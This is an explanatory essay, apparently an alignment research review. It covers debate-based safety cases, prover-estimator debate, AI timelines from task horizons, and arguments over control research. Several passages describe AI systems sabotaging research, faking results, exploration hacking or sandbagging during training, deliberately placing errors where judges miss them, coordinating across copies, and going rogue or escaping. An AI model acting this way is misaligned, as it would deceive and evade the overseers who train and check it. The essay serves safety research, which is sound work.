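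Experiments alone may be too weak to show that a model is safe. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the results rule out only failure rates above about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean tests the true rate could still be 1%, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests. Even then, the results carry over only if the model behaves the same way in use as in tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed instances. That is encouraging evidence about those four models, but their successors may behave differently.

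The team started with honesty because a misaligned system would often need to deceive people to do large-scale harm. People could also ask an honest system whether a plan was dangerous. Honesty is easier to define than most other aims, and people can sometimes check it.

### The debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside a company. Their main concern is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and does one or two weeks of human work in that time. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre.

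The company trains the agent through debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judges the argument, and the winner receives a reward. The judge does not have to understand the whole subject. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that submits a large piece of software. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a step that uses a software library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is installed, which a human can check quickly.

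A debate follows a single path through a large tree of arguments. If each claim splits into ten subclaims and the debate goes six levels deep, the tree has a million end points and the judge examines one. The hope is that if both sides play well, the result will match what a judge would conclude after examining the whole tree.

Good play here means an equilibrium, in which neither side can improve its average reward by changing its own policy. Buhl and colleagues list four claims that a developer would have to defend. In these claims, ε is the highest error rate the developer can accept.

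| Claim | Main support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game | Proof that suitable models exist, and signs that training has levelled off | Models may avoid strategies that would earn more reward |
| At any such equilibrium, the system is rarely wrong | The asymptotic guarantee, and studies of human judges | Arguments with flaws nobody can find, and systematic human error |
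| The error rate stays below ε during use | Continued training | Training corrects an error only after it happens |
| With an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome | Analysis of the setting | The system may choose where its errors fall |

The guarantee mainly covers the second claim, and only part of it. A proof can show that debate gives nearly the same answers as a judge who examines the whole tree, but not that those answers are true. Random mistakes by human judges should average out during training, but their shared biases will not. An AI system might also use a word in different senses in different branches of its argument, which a judge who sees only one branch would miss. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

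For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as a hostile system could make it, as control researchers do. They consider it debatable whether their safety case is an example of alignment, control or both.

### Arguments with flaws that nobody can find

The original theorems about debate showed that a judge with modest resources can settle extremely hard questions if both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limits, and experiments with human debaters revealed a problem that this assumption had hidden. In 2020, Beth Barnes described it as the problem of obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate, even if both know it exists.

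Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can quickly test the number and learn that it is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows this is false but has to say which range contains one. With unlimited computing power, the honest debater could search every range and win. Without it, the dishonest debater benefits from the same difficulty of factoring that keeps some kinds of public-key encryption secure.

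If there is one flaw and the honest debater has to guess among ten subclaims at each of six levels, it finds the flaw in only one debate in a million. Training would then reward the dishonest debater almost every time.

### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to remove this advantage by changing who has to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, a prover, Alice, gives an answer and breaks her argument into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, assigns a probability to each one. Alice then picks one subclaim for further debate and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this until they reach a question a human can judge.

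At each level, Alice gains in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she correctly names its direction, and loses if she names the wrong direction. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers. Before the last level, the protocol measures his error by comparing his earlier probability with the one implied by his new probabilities. At the last level, it uses the human's judgement. Alice also gets a small reward at the start that depends on how closely Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

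Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. If Alice picks one, bets that 90% is too low, and a human settles the question, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so her average gain is zero. She can profit only if she can identify a mistake in Bob's probabilities, so hiding a flaw no longer helps her.

Bob can also use the method to cast doubt on a true argument by slightly lowering his probabilities for many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of changing whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε probability of being wrong.

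Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, and the claim is that most studies show this. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so it is stable with ρ = 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim has at most a 4% chance of changing. A proof with 100 essential steps has ρ = 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and exactly one step is always wrong, the proof is certain to fail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might use machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keep debate for less exact ones.

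The guarantee against false answers does not depend on stability, but instability makes the protocol less useful. If Alice's only argument for a true answer is unstable, Bob can defeat it, and people do not get that answer.

### What the theorem requires

The main result concerns an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a policy first and Bob responds to it. For a debate with d levels below the first, it states that

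P(Alice's answer is correct) > 1 − 5ε

under three conditions. Alice must be able to answer every subquestion correctly, except on a share of questions no larger than ε/ρ^(d+1). Her argument must be stable with the same small share of exceptions. Finally, the policies must be so close to equilibrium that neither player could gain as much as ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing.

These conditions can be demanding. If ε is 0.01, ρ is 4 and d is 6, the theorem guarantees that Alice is right more than 95% of the time. But ρ^(d+1) is then 16,384, so the first two conditions can each fail on at most about one question in 1.6 million. Training must also bring the players to within 0.0000006 of their best possible rewards, where the final level alone is worth up to 1. Debate might also work under weaker conditions, but the theorem doesn't imply that it would.

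Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. The bound on the size of his computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The proof builds Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists open problems, including how to reduce the factors in the bound and how to find natural assumptions under which a faster method would work.

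An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected definition. A developer who relied on such a proof would have to allow for such mistakes as well as for false assumptions.

### Training may never reach the equilibrium

The asymptotically optimal agents described earlier had to try everything, including actions that led into traps. A neural network trained with rewards can leave some strategies untried, and training cannot reinforce a strategy the network never tries.

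This can happen by accident, but a model that understood its training might do it on purpose. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and define it as strategically changing what one explores during training to influence the result. For example, a debater might know a strong counterargument that it wants to hide from humans. If it uses the argument only once in a billion debates, the chance that the argument appears in a million training debates is about 0.1%. The debater's reward would level off, much as it would at a real equilibrium. The guarantee assumes enough training time, and the model's own behaviour determines how much is enough.

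Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case would need "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the models are not giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. Nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees. One proposal is to hold Alice's policy fixed and keep training Bob against her. If her reward does not fall much, that is some evidence she was not exploration hacking. Another is to estimate what more exploration could achieve by taking the best of many attempts by a trusted model. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that developers will also need new methods for looking inside the network. They still prefer this problem to detecting scheming directly, because missed reward is easier to define than a hidden motive.

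*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem can occur in language models. The researchers trained models to underperform on certain tasks while still doing well on related ones. The models then resisted further training with rewards that should have brought out their full ability. Monitoring could detect these models, and training them on examples of good work quickly restored their performance. Because the researchers trained the behaviour in, the experiment does not show that ordinary training would produce it. They also found that frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back when they have enough information about their training.

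A model with no such intention might also fail to reach the equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues cite a result that computers can solve games of this type efficiently if they store a separate entry for each situation, but they call this weak evidence because debate between neural networks does not meet that condition. Ordinary training might settle on a pair of policies that no small change would improve, even though a better pair exists.

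Results from the reviewed debate experiments, mostly from 2022 to 2024, are mixed. Debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not when there was little or no difference in information. Most of the experiments used the same reading-comprehension dataset and debates with few levels, so they provide little evidence about whether long recursive debates work.

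### Where the remaining errors fall

Even if training reaches the equilibrium, a success rate of 1 − ε allows errors. If ε is 0.0001 and a system takes ten million actions, about 1,000 of them will be wrong. Learning theory usually treats such errors as randomly distributed among the cases the system encounters. UK AISI points out that the worst case for safety is a capable model that controls where its errors occur.

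Suppose that the ten million actions make up 10,000 research projects of 1,000 actions each, and that sabotaging a project takes five bad actions. If errors occur at random, a project has 0.1 errors on average, and the chance that at least one of the 10,000 projects has five or more is about 0.08%. A model that placed its 1,000 errors deliberately could sabotage 200 projects. Both models have the same error rate, so a guarantee about the rate doesn't distinguish between them.

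Buhl and colleagues deal with this by estimating how many bad actions serious sabotage would take and arguing that the agent couldn't take that many before the data centre is reset. Their argument requires that separate runs don't coordinate, but they acknowledge that copies of the same system might do so without communicating. For instance, every copy might behave well except when it recognised a project on one particular subject.

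Repeated checks also help less against deliberate errors. In the safety case, the company accepts the agent's final paper only if it passes several separate debates. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of missing a flaw, all three of three debates would miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if the agent chose a flaw that exploits a bias all the judges share, three debates might be no better than one. Some harmful choices might not count as errors at all. Pfau describes a model that gives reasonable advice every time but consistently steers researchers away from a promising line of work.

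### When continued training is enough

The third claim in the safety case relies on continuing to train the system while people use it. The company puts the agent's actions through debate and updates the model every k decisions. If c is the most that any single decision can cost and the training objective is perfect, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, is at most of the order of

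c · k · √T

Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision tends to zero. For example, if the worst decision costs £1,000 and the company retrains the model every ten decisions, the bound on total loss, ignoring constant factors, is £10 million over a million decisions, or £10 per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is £100 million, or £1 per decision. If debate leaves an error rate of ε′, the bound also includes a term c · ε′ · T, which stays constant per decision. With ε′ = 0.0001, this term adds 10 pence per decision.

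This guarantee is useful to a company that can absorb many £1,000 mistakes. If one decision could cause £10 billion of damage, the same formula gives a bound of £100 trillion over the first million decisions. The bound is still true but gives no protection. Training after a catastrophe cannot undo it, just as further learning cannot get an agent out of a trap.

Buhl and colleagues accept that their third and fourth claims fail when a small number of errors can be catastrophic. They suggest having the system propose many candidate actions and applying debate to them before it carries any out, which would reduce the expected loss but not solve the whole problem. They also think a system with a proven low error rate would in practice probably be close to fully aligned, perhaps because human judges are less likely to miss the most serious errors. This explanation is plausible for accidental errors,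 but a system that chose its errors would look for serious ones that judges miss.

The safety case could still apply to some important uses. For example, an early transformative system in a carefully restricted setting might help with alignment research without being able to do great harm in a few steps.

### Limits on reaching agreement

Limit results can also count against alignment proposals. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement among N agents, some human and some artificial, about M objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every possible state of a task. The agents exchange messages until their estimates of each objective's expected value differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

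If the agents start with the same prior beliefs, an earlier theorem by Scott Aaronson shows that two of them can agree on one objective after a number of messages that does not depend on the number of states. Nayebi drops that assumption, since people and AI systems will often start from different beliefs. He proves that rational agents with unlimited computing power can then reach agreement after a number of messages of the order of

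M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²)

where D is the number of possible states in the largest task. A task with 50 yes-or-no features has 2⁵⁰ states, or about a quadrillion. At 1,000 messages per second, a quadrillion messages would take more than 30,000 years. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 128.

This formula is an upper bound, so a faster method may exist. Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which shows that no method can be efficient when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages can still agree with high probability, but his bounds for them grow exponentially with the number of states, agents and tasks.

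These results count against any proposal to bring people and AI systems quickly into agreement on every objective, whatever the objectives are. Faster computers and greater willingness to cooperate would not make such a proposal work, because Nayebi's agents already have unlimited computing power and want to agree. But like a guarantee in the limit, a lower bound on growth gives little information about small cases. It does not show that two agents would struggle to agree on five objectives, or on many objectives with a simple common structure. Nayebi also discusses conditions that make agreement more feasible, including ways to avoid the explosion in the number of states.

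Agreement in this sense is also different from safety. A system that always stops when people tell it to could be safe without agreeing with them about much else. Conversely, the agents would satisfy Nayebi's definition if a persuasive AI system convinced everyone to adopt its estimates. The debate safety case avoids some of this difficulty because it covers only questions about AI research and excludes value judgements, so people don't have to settle all their objectives before using it.

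### The current position

Buhl and colleagues concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet make a strong alignment argument from their sketch, and presented it mainly as a way to identify missing research. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally, because AI researchers tend to write them to justify a system after developing it, whereas safety-critical industries use them to guide risk reduction throughout a system's life. This criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which specifies how to train and restrict a system that does not exist yet, though the sketch still lacks some of the evidence its argument needs.

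In 2026, Irving and several other members of UK AISI's alignment team joined researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn, to start a non-profit called Resolution. Its founders acknowledge that asymptotic guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and do not plan to prove any for the latter. They intend to prove guarantees that depend on assumptions about training, and then to make real training match those assumptions as closely as possible. They say debate is useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training cannot reach them, and they want learning theory to help predict which equilibria training will reach.

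The theorems would then serve mainly as guides to designing a training process, and developers would need experiments to find out how far real training departs from them. Resolution is pursuing several other lines of research. Irving explained in *Reflections on AISI* that he and his colleagues have no single bet that is "all that likely to work".

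## What does analysis of the critical period measure, and can the period be predicted?

Researchers will need time to find out whether real training can meet the conditions of theorems like the debate result. The time they have depends partly on the critical period between early transformative AI and superintelligence. Near-term analysis tries to estimate five things about this period.

| Quantity | What analysts want to know | Typical evidence |
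|---|---|---|
| Start | When AI will speed up research dramatically | Tests on long tasks, speed-ups inside AI companies |
| Length | How long it will then take to reach superintelligence | Capability trends, models of automated research |
| Safety work | How much useful research people and AI systems can do in that time | Staff numbers, computing power, agents' success rates |
| AI systems' options | What a system could gain by acting against its developers, and how likely it would be to succeed | The system's access and abilities, tests of safeguards |
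| Response to warnings | Whether developers and governments would change course | What they did after earlier incidents |

*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that if transformative AI arrives later, progress after it will probably be slower, giving institutions more warning and more time to react. So someone who expects the critical period to start soon should also expect it to be short.

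The length of the period also depends on where one puts its end. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* measures the gap between human-level AI and an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if it controlled laboratories and factories. Someone who ends the period when AI can do all white-collar work will get a shorter length from the same forecast.

A longer period does not always allow more safety work. Suppose it would take 14 months to get from one level of capability to another without AI's help, but AI doubles the speed of both capability and safety research. Researchers do twice as much safety work each month but have only seven months, so the total is the same. AI helps with safety only if it speeds up safety research more than everything else, or if developers move people and computing power into safety.

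Some evidence suggests that developers do this after a warning. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and grew faster after the attack on Hugging Face in July. The figure measures effort, not results. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research hopes for stronger reactions, and part of his strategy is for developers to catch AI systems trying to escape and publicize the attempts.

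### When would an AI system seek power?

The power-seeking theorems do not establish whether an agent's other concerns would restrain it. Carlsmith takes up this question in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, which sets out what would have to be true for an AI system to "go rogue", meaning to seek power in ways its developers did not intend.

The system has to be an agent that makes plans, sticks to them, and understands the world well enough to consider a rogue plan. It also has to care about consequences far enough ahead for power to be useful. For example, an agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into other computers, even if the extra computing power would help. Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet or nearly meet these conditions, because an AI that can run a company or carry out a research project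 needs most of these properties.

Finally, the system has to prefer, on balance, its best rogue plan to its best alternative. Carlsmith thinks people have neglected this condition, and he is much less sure that future systems will meet it. He compares the system to an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She would consider how much she likes her present life, wants the money, and objects to lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught.

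In a simple numerical version, an AI system goes rogue if

p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

where p is its chance of success and the other letters measure what it cares about.

| Symbol | Carlsmith's term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| S | Satisfaction | The value of its best option that is not rogue |
| A | Ambition | The value of the power it would gain |
| I | Inhibition | How much it objects to what it would have to do to succeed |
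| F | Failure aversion | How much it dislikes trying and failing |

If inhibition (I) and failure aversion (F) are both zero, the system goes rogue when p is greater than S/A, which is the rule for reward hijacking from the discussion of AIXI. Raising either I or F makes the condition harder to meet.

Developers can act on either side of this calculation. "Option control" means shaping what the system can do, for example by making a rogue plan less likely to work, and "motivation control" means shaping what it wants.

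| Measures taken | p | I | Value of going rogue | Goes rogue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 2 | 4.40 | Yes |
| Better safeguards | 0.6 | 2 | 3.20 | Yes |
| Better motivations | 0.7 | 3.5 | 3.35 | Yes |
| Both | 0.6 | 3.5 | 2.30 | No |

Better motives and stronger safeguards are enough only in combination. Carlsmith argues that researchers focus too much on the extreme cases of systems that people could trust with any amount of power and safeguards that would hold against the worst possible motives. Societies prevent crime without either extreme, by making crimes difficult and teaching children that crime is wrong.

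The classic argument that a superintelligence would take over concerns a limiting case of this formula. In Nick Bostrom's terms, an agent has a "decisive strategic advantage" if it is far enough ahead of everyone else to achieve complete world domination. If such an agent could take over easily and in many ways, p would be close to 1. The agent could also choose a method it did not object to, so I would be close to 0. The condition then becomes A > S, and even a slight preference for being in charge would be enough to satisfy it. Carlsmith thinks a superintelligent agent might well end up in this position, especially if progress is fast, but he also thinks people should try to prevent this and may be able to.

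In the critical period, p may be well below 1, so all five numbers matter. Developers can learn something about p by attacking their own safeguards. They have no reliable way to measure the other four, which depend on what the system values. A small change in any of those four can reverse the answer.

### Estimating the length from task horizons

Most attempts to put dates on the period use METR's time horizon. METR gives AI systems tasks that people have also done and measures each task's difficulty by how long it took the people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half of its attempts. This number has grown roughly exponentially, so it is easy to extrapolate.

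Suppose the best model has a horizon of 16 hours (two working days), and we want to know when models will reach 167 hours (about one working month). That takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings, and how long they take depends on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | From 16 to 167 hours | From 40 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 6 months |
| 3.6 months | 12 months | 7 months |
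| 4 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 14 months |

The 89-day figure is the doubling time since 2024 in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and seven months is METR's older estimate for the trend from 2019 on. Sixteen hours is a natural starting point because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned in 2026 that measurements above that length were unreliable with METR's task set at the time.

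METR has since published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now 3.6 months. The 40-hour column is included because of this report, and the wait it shows is about 40% shorter.

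The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026, on the forum LessWrong) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then be anything from 17 to 92 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would take between three months and a year to reach 167 hours.

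The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Even a perfect measurement would not give the length of the critical period, because nobody knows which horizons mark its start and end. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, used METR's horizons to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear which horizon corresponded to that milestone, or whether any finite one did.

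They added that people disagree strongly about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as developers use more computing power and better algorithms. The answer makes little difference over three or four doublings but a lot over ten. Ten doublings from 16 hours would give a horizon of about eight working years. If each doubling takes four months, reaching that horizon would take 40 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it would take 26 months, and the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. The data so far may fit either curve.

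### Tests and real work

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these extrapolations greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. METR's tasks mostly have answers a computer can check, while real research is messier. OpenAI's internal data support him on present ability. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours, which is less than a tenth of a working week.

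The same data are less favourable to Naam on the rate of growth. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The length of task that agents could complete 23% of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds much slower growth from June to October, but he uses an 80% success rate. His figures are more relevant to someone who needs reliable agents.

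AI performance also varies widely between kinds of work, which an average doesn't show. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. If safety research needs more judgement than capability research, AI could shorten the critical period well before it could help much with the work people need to do during that period.

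### How far the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how hard it is to predict when the critical period will start. The milestones below differ, since automating coding is easier than automating research.

| Date of forecast | Prediction |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous one |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
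| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed progress |

The first two forecasts come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The last comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which defines the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

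They changed their minds mainly because of a METR report on Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined the company's internal data between August and October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI had therefore sped up progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

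Others were surprised too, including Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and argues that the companies' statements had pointed to this result.

But the report only weakly supports such a large change. Infobae notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. The main index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the improvement. METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the investigation and was not confident in that conclusion.

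Different methods give different dates from the new evidence. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. One method used staff members' own reports of how much AI helped them, and those reports may be too optimistic.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. He concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later. This is sensible advice given how much the forecasts have moved. For example, a company that spends its whole safety budget on emergency measures for 2027 will have done little to prepare for superintelligence arriving in 2032.

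### Predicting the end without the path

An alternative is to reason from the end of the process. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI hold that the end of a process can be easier to predict than its path. Someone who drops a marble into a bowl knows it will come to rest at the bottom without working out how it will bounce.

MIRI's *The Problem* uses this kind of reasoning, which doesn't require forecasting which company will build superintelligence first or in what year. It argues that AI with human-level generality would probably lead to superintelligence quickly, because the human level isn't a natural stopping point. At Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. MIRI expects human extinction if developers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Its research leaders put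 the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

Predictions about the path are more likely to be wrong. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole scenario has an 11% chance. Eli Lifland, who helped write the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, accepts in AXRP's *50* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true. He still thinks working through a detailed story is useful, even if the story is unlikely, because it produces specific hypotheses.

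The argument from the endpoint works only if nearly all the likely paths end in the same place. A marble on a ridge between two valleys could end up in either, depending on a small push at the start. MIRI's prediction also assumes that developers will still be using something like today's methods and understanding, which would be most likely to change during the critical period.

Shlegeris made a similar objection in an online discussion of *The Problem*. He argued that if near-human systems exist for several years before superintelligence, people will see that AI is serious. They could also study misalignment in systems too weak to take over, and use those systems for research and defence. He thought such a window, if it lasted three years, would make the risk much harder to analyse, but after trying, he considered a takeover about a third as likely. He put the overall probability of takeover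 at about 35%.

One participant who defended MIRI replied that high confidence in predictions about this window is never justified, and that the hopeful stories would probably fail together. Suppose there are five ways to avoid disaster, each with a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 67% if they are independent, but only 20% if they all depend on the same thing, such as developers noticing a subtle problem in time.

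Yudkowsky argued that gradual progress does not remove the main difficulty. He compared AI to a dragon that people raise in a city. However slowly it grows, they will one day have to rely on what they learned from a small dragon to manage one that could burn the city down, and they may have only one chance to get it right.

Shlegeris agreed that this risk can't be eliminated but did not think this meant the lessons would probably fail to carry over. By analogy, he said, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He also pointed out that AI systems might start plotting against people well before or well after they become capable enough to win. If they start well before, developers can study the plotting and test remedies while the systems are still weak. If they start well after, developers will have highly capable systems that are not plotting and can help.

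Shlegeris has the better argument about what an analysis should include, because a few years with near-human systems could change what people know and what they do. But his factor of three is a personal judgement. Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their forecast for the start of this window by more than a year in three months, so an estimate that depends on the window's length may soon change too.

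### Making the period longer

The critical period is also hard to predict because its length depends partly on people's choices. Lifland and colleagues' dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down, but they recommend an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on course to align a superhuman AI researcher. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, and has warned that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months.

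In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for the industry to slow AI development. A two-week pause is short compared with any estimate in the horizon table, but a delay of a year or two would be a large change. If the wait for month-long tasks is seven months, a one-year delay would make it almost three times as long.

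The timing of a pause also matters. A pause before early transformative AI delays the start of the critical period and may leave its length unchanged. Researchers get more time, but without the help of transformative systems. A pause after that point lengthens the critical period, and researchers can use those systems if the systems are safe enough. A longer period also leaves more time for something to go wrong. With a constant 1% chance of catastrophe each month, the total risk is about 13% over 14 months and 70% over ten years. A long delay therefore has to reduce the monthly risk as well as postpone superintelligence.

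The most ambitious proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* that the aim was to spread development over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

The two countries would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and several companies would develop AI slowly and openly. The companies would share almost everything except their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders could check their safety work. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the plan, describe a cautious decade in which people solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. The economy would still grow very fast.

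Some critics reject the reasons for the plan. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. The newsletter Faster, Please says one of the scenario's main premises is so absurd that it casts doubt on the rest. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right policy to people who probably won't listen. That is a reason to publish the plan, but someone deciding what to work on now also needs to know how likely governments are to adopt it.

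Any agreement to slow down would need a measure of how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI proposed using the perplexity of its models after their initial training on text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Perplexity is more precise than a time horizon, and measuring it does not require long tasks that people have also completed. But later training with rewards can make a model much more capable, and a limit on perplexity alone would not slow those gains.

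## Is most of the risk in the first transformative systems or in later ones?

The best use of the critical period depends on which systems pose most of the risk, as well as on how long the period lasts. If the first transformative systems are likely to escape or seize power, people should concentrate on restraining them. These systems matter mainly for what people do with their help if most of the danger comes from superintelligence. Wentworth took this second view in his 2025 essay against control research and concluded that control does little to improve humanity's chance of survival.

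### Wentworth's two stages

Wentworth starts with a deliberately simplified model in which companies first have early transformative AI and later have superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower everyone unless people have already solved some hard technical problems. Nobody currently knows how to solve them, so proponents of control hope the early systems will help.

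Wentworth argues that, in practice, control researchers study only deliberate deception in early systems. He hears many researchers put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 2% to 20%, roughly how likely they think an early system is to scheme successfully. He thinks that range is sensible for that danger but leaves out most of the risk.

In the failure he considers most typical, described in the first section, an alignment team asks an early system how to align a superintelligence and mistakes slop for a solution. The system isn't scheming, but the team has only worked on much weaker systems, so it is poorly placed to notice the error. The company then lets its systems improve themselves, and people discover the mistake too late or never.

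Wentworth illustrates this with a screenshot of AI-generated pictures of baby peacocks, which show tiny birds with fanned-out tails. Real chicks look nothing like this, but someone who has never seen one has no easy way to tell. Catching the error requires someone to look at a real chick, and nobody will be able to examine a real superintelligence before they need to have aligned it.

The story has several variants. The company might never consult its alignment team, or might only want to look responsible. A sycophantic system might persuade team members that their favourite ideas work. If the team asks the system to attack its own proposal, the system may return reassuring arguments with fatal loopholes, since these are easier to find than a real solution. A test might correctly show that the system is not scheming without showing that its proposal works.

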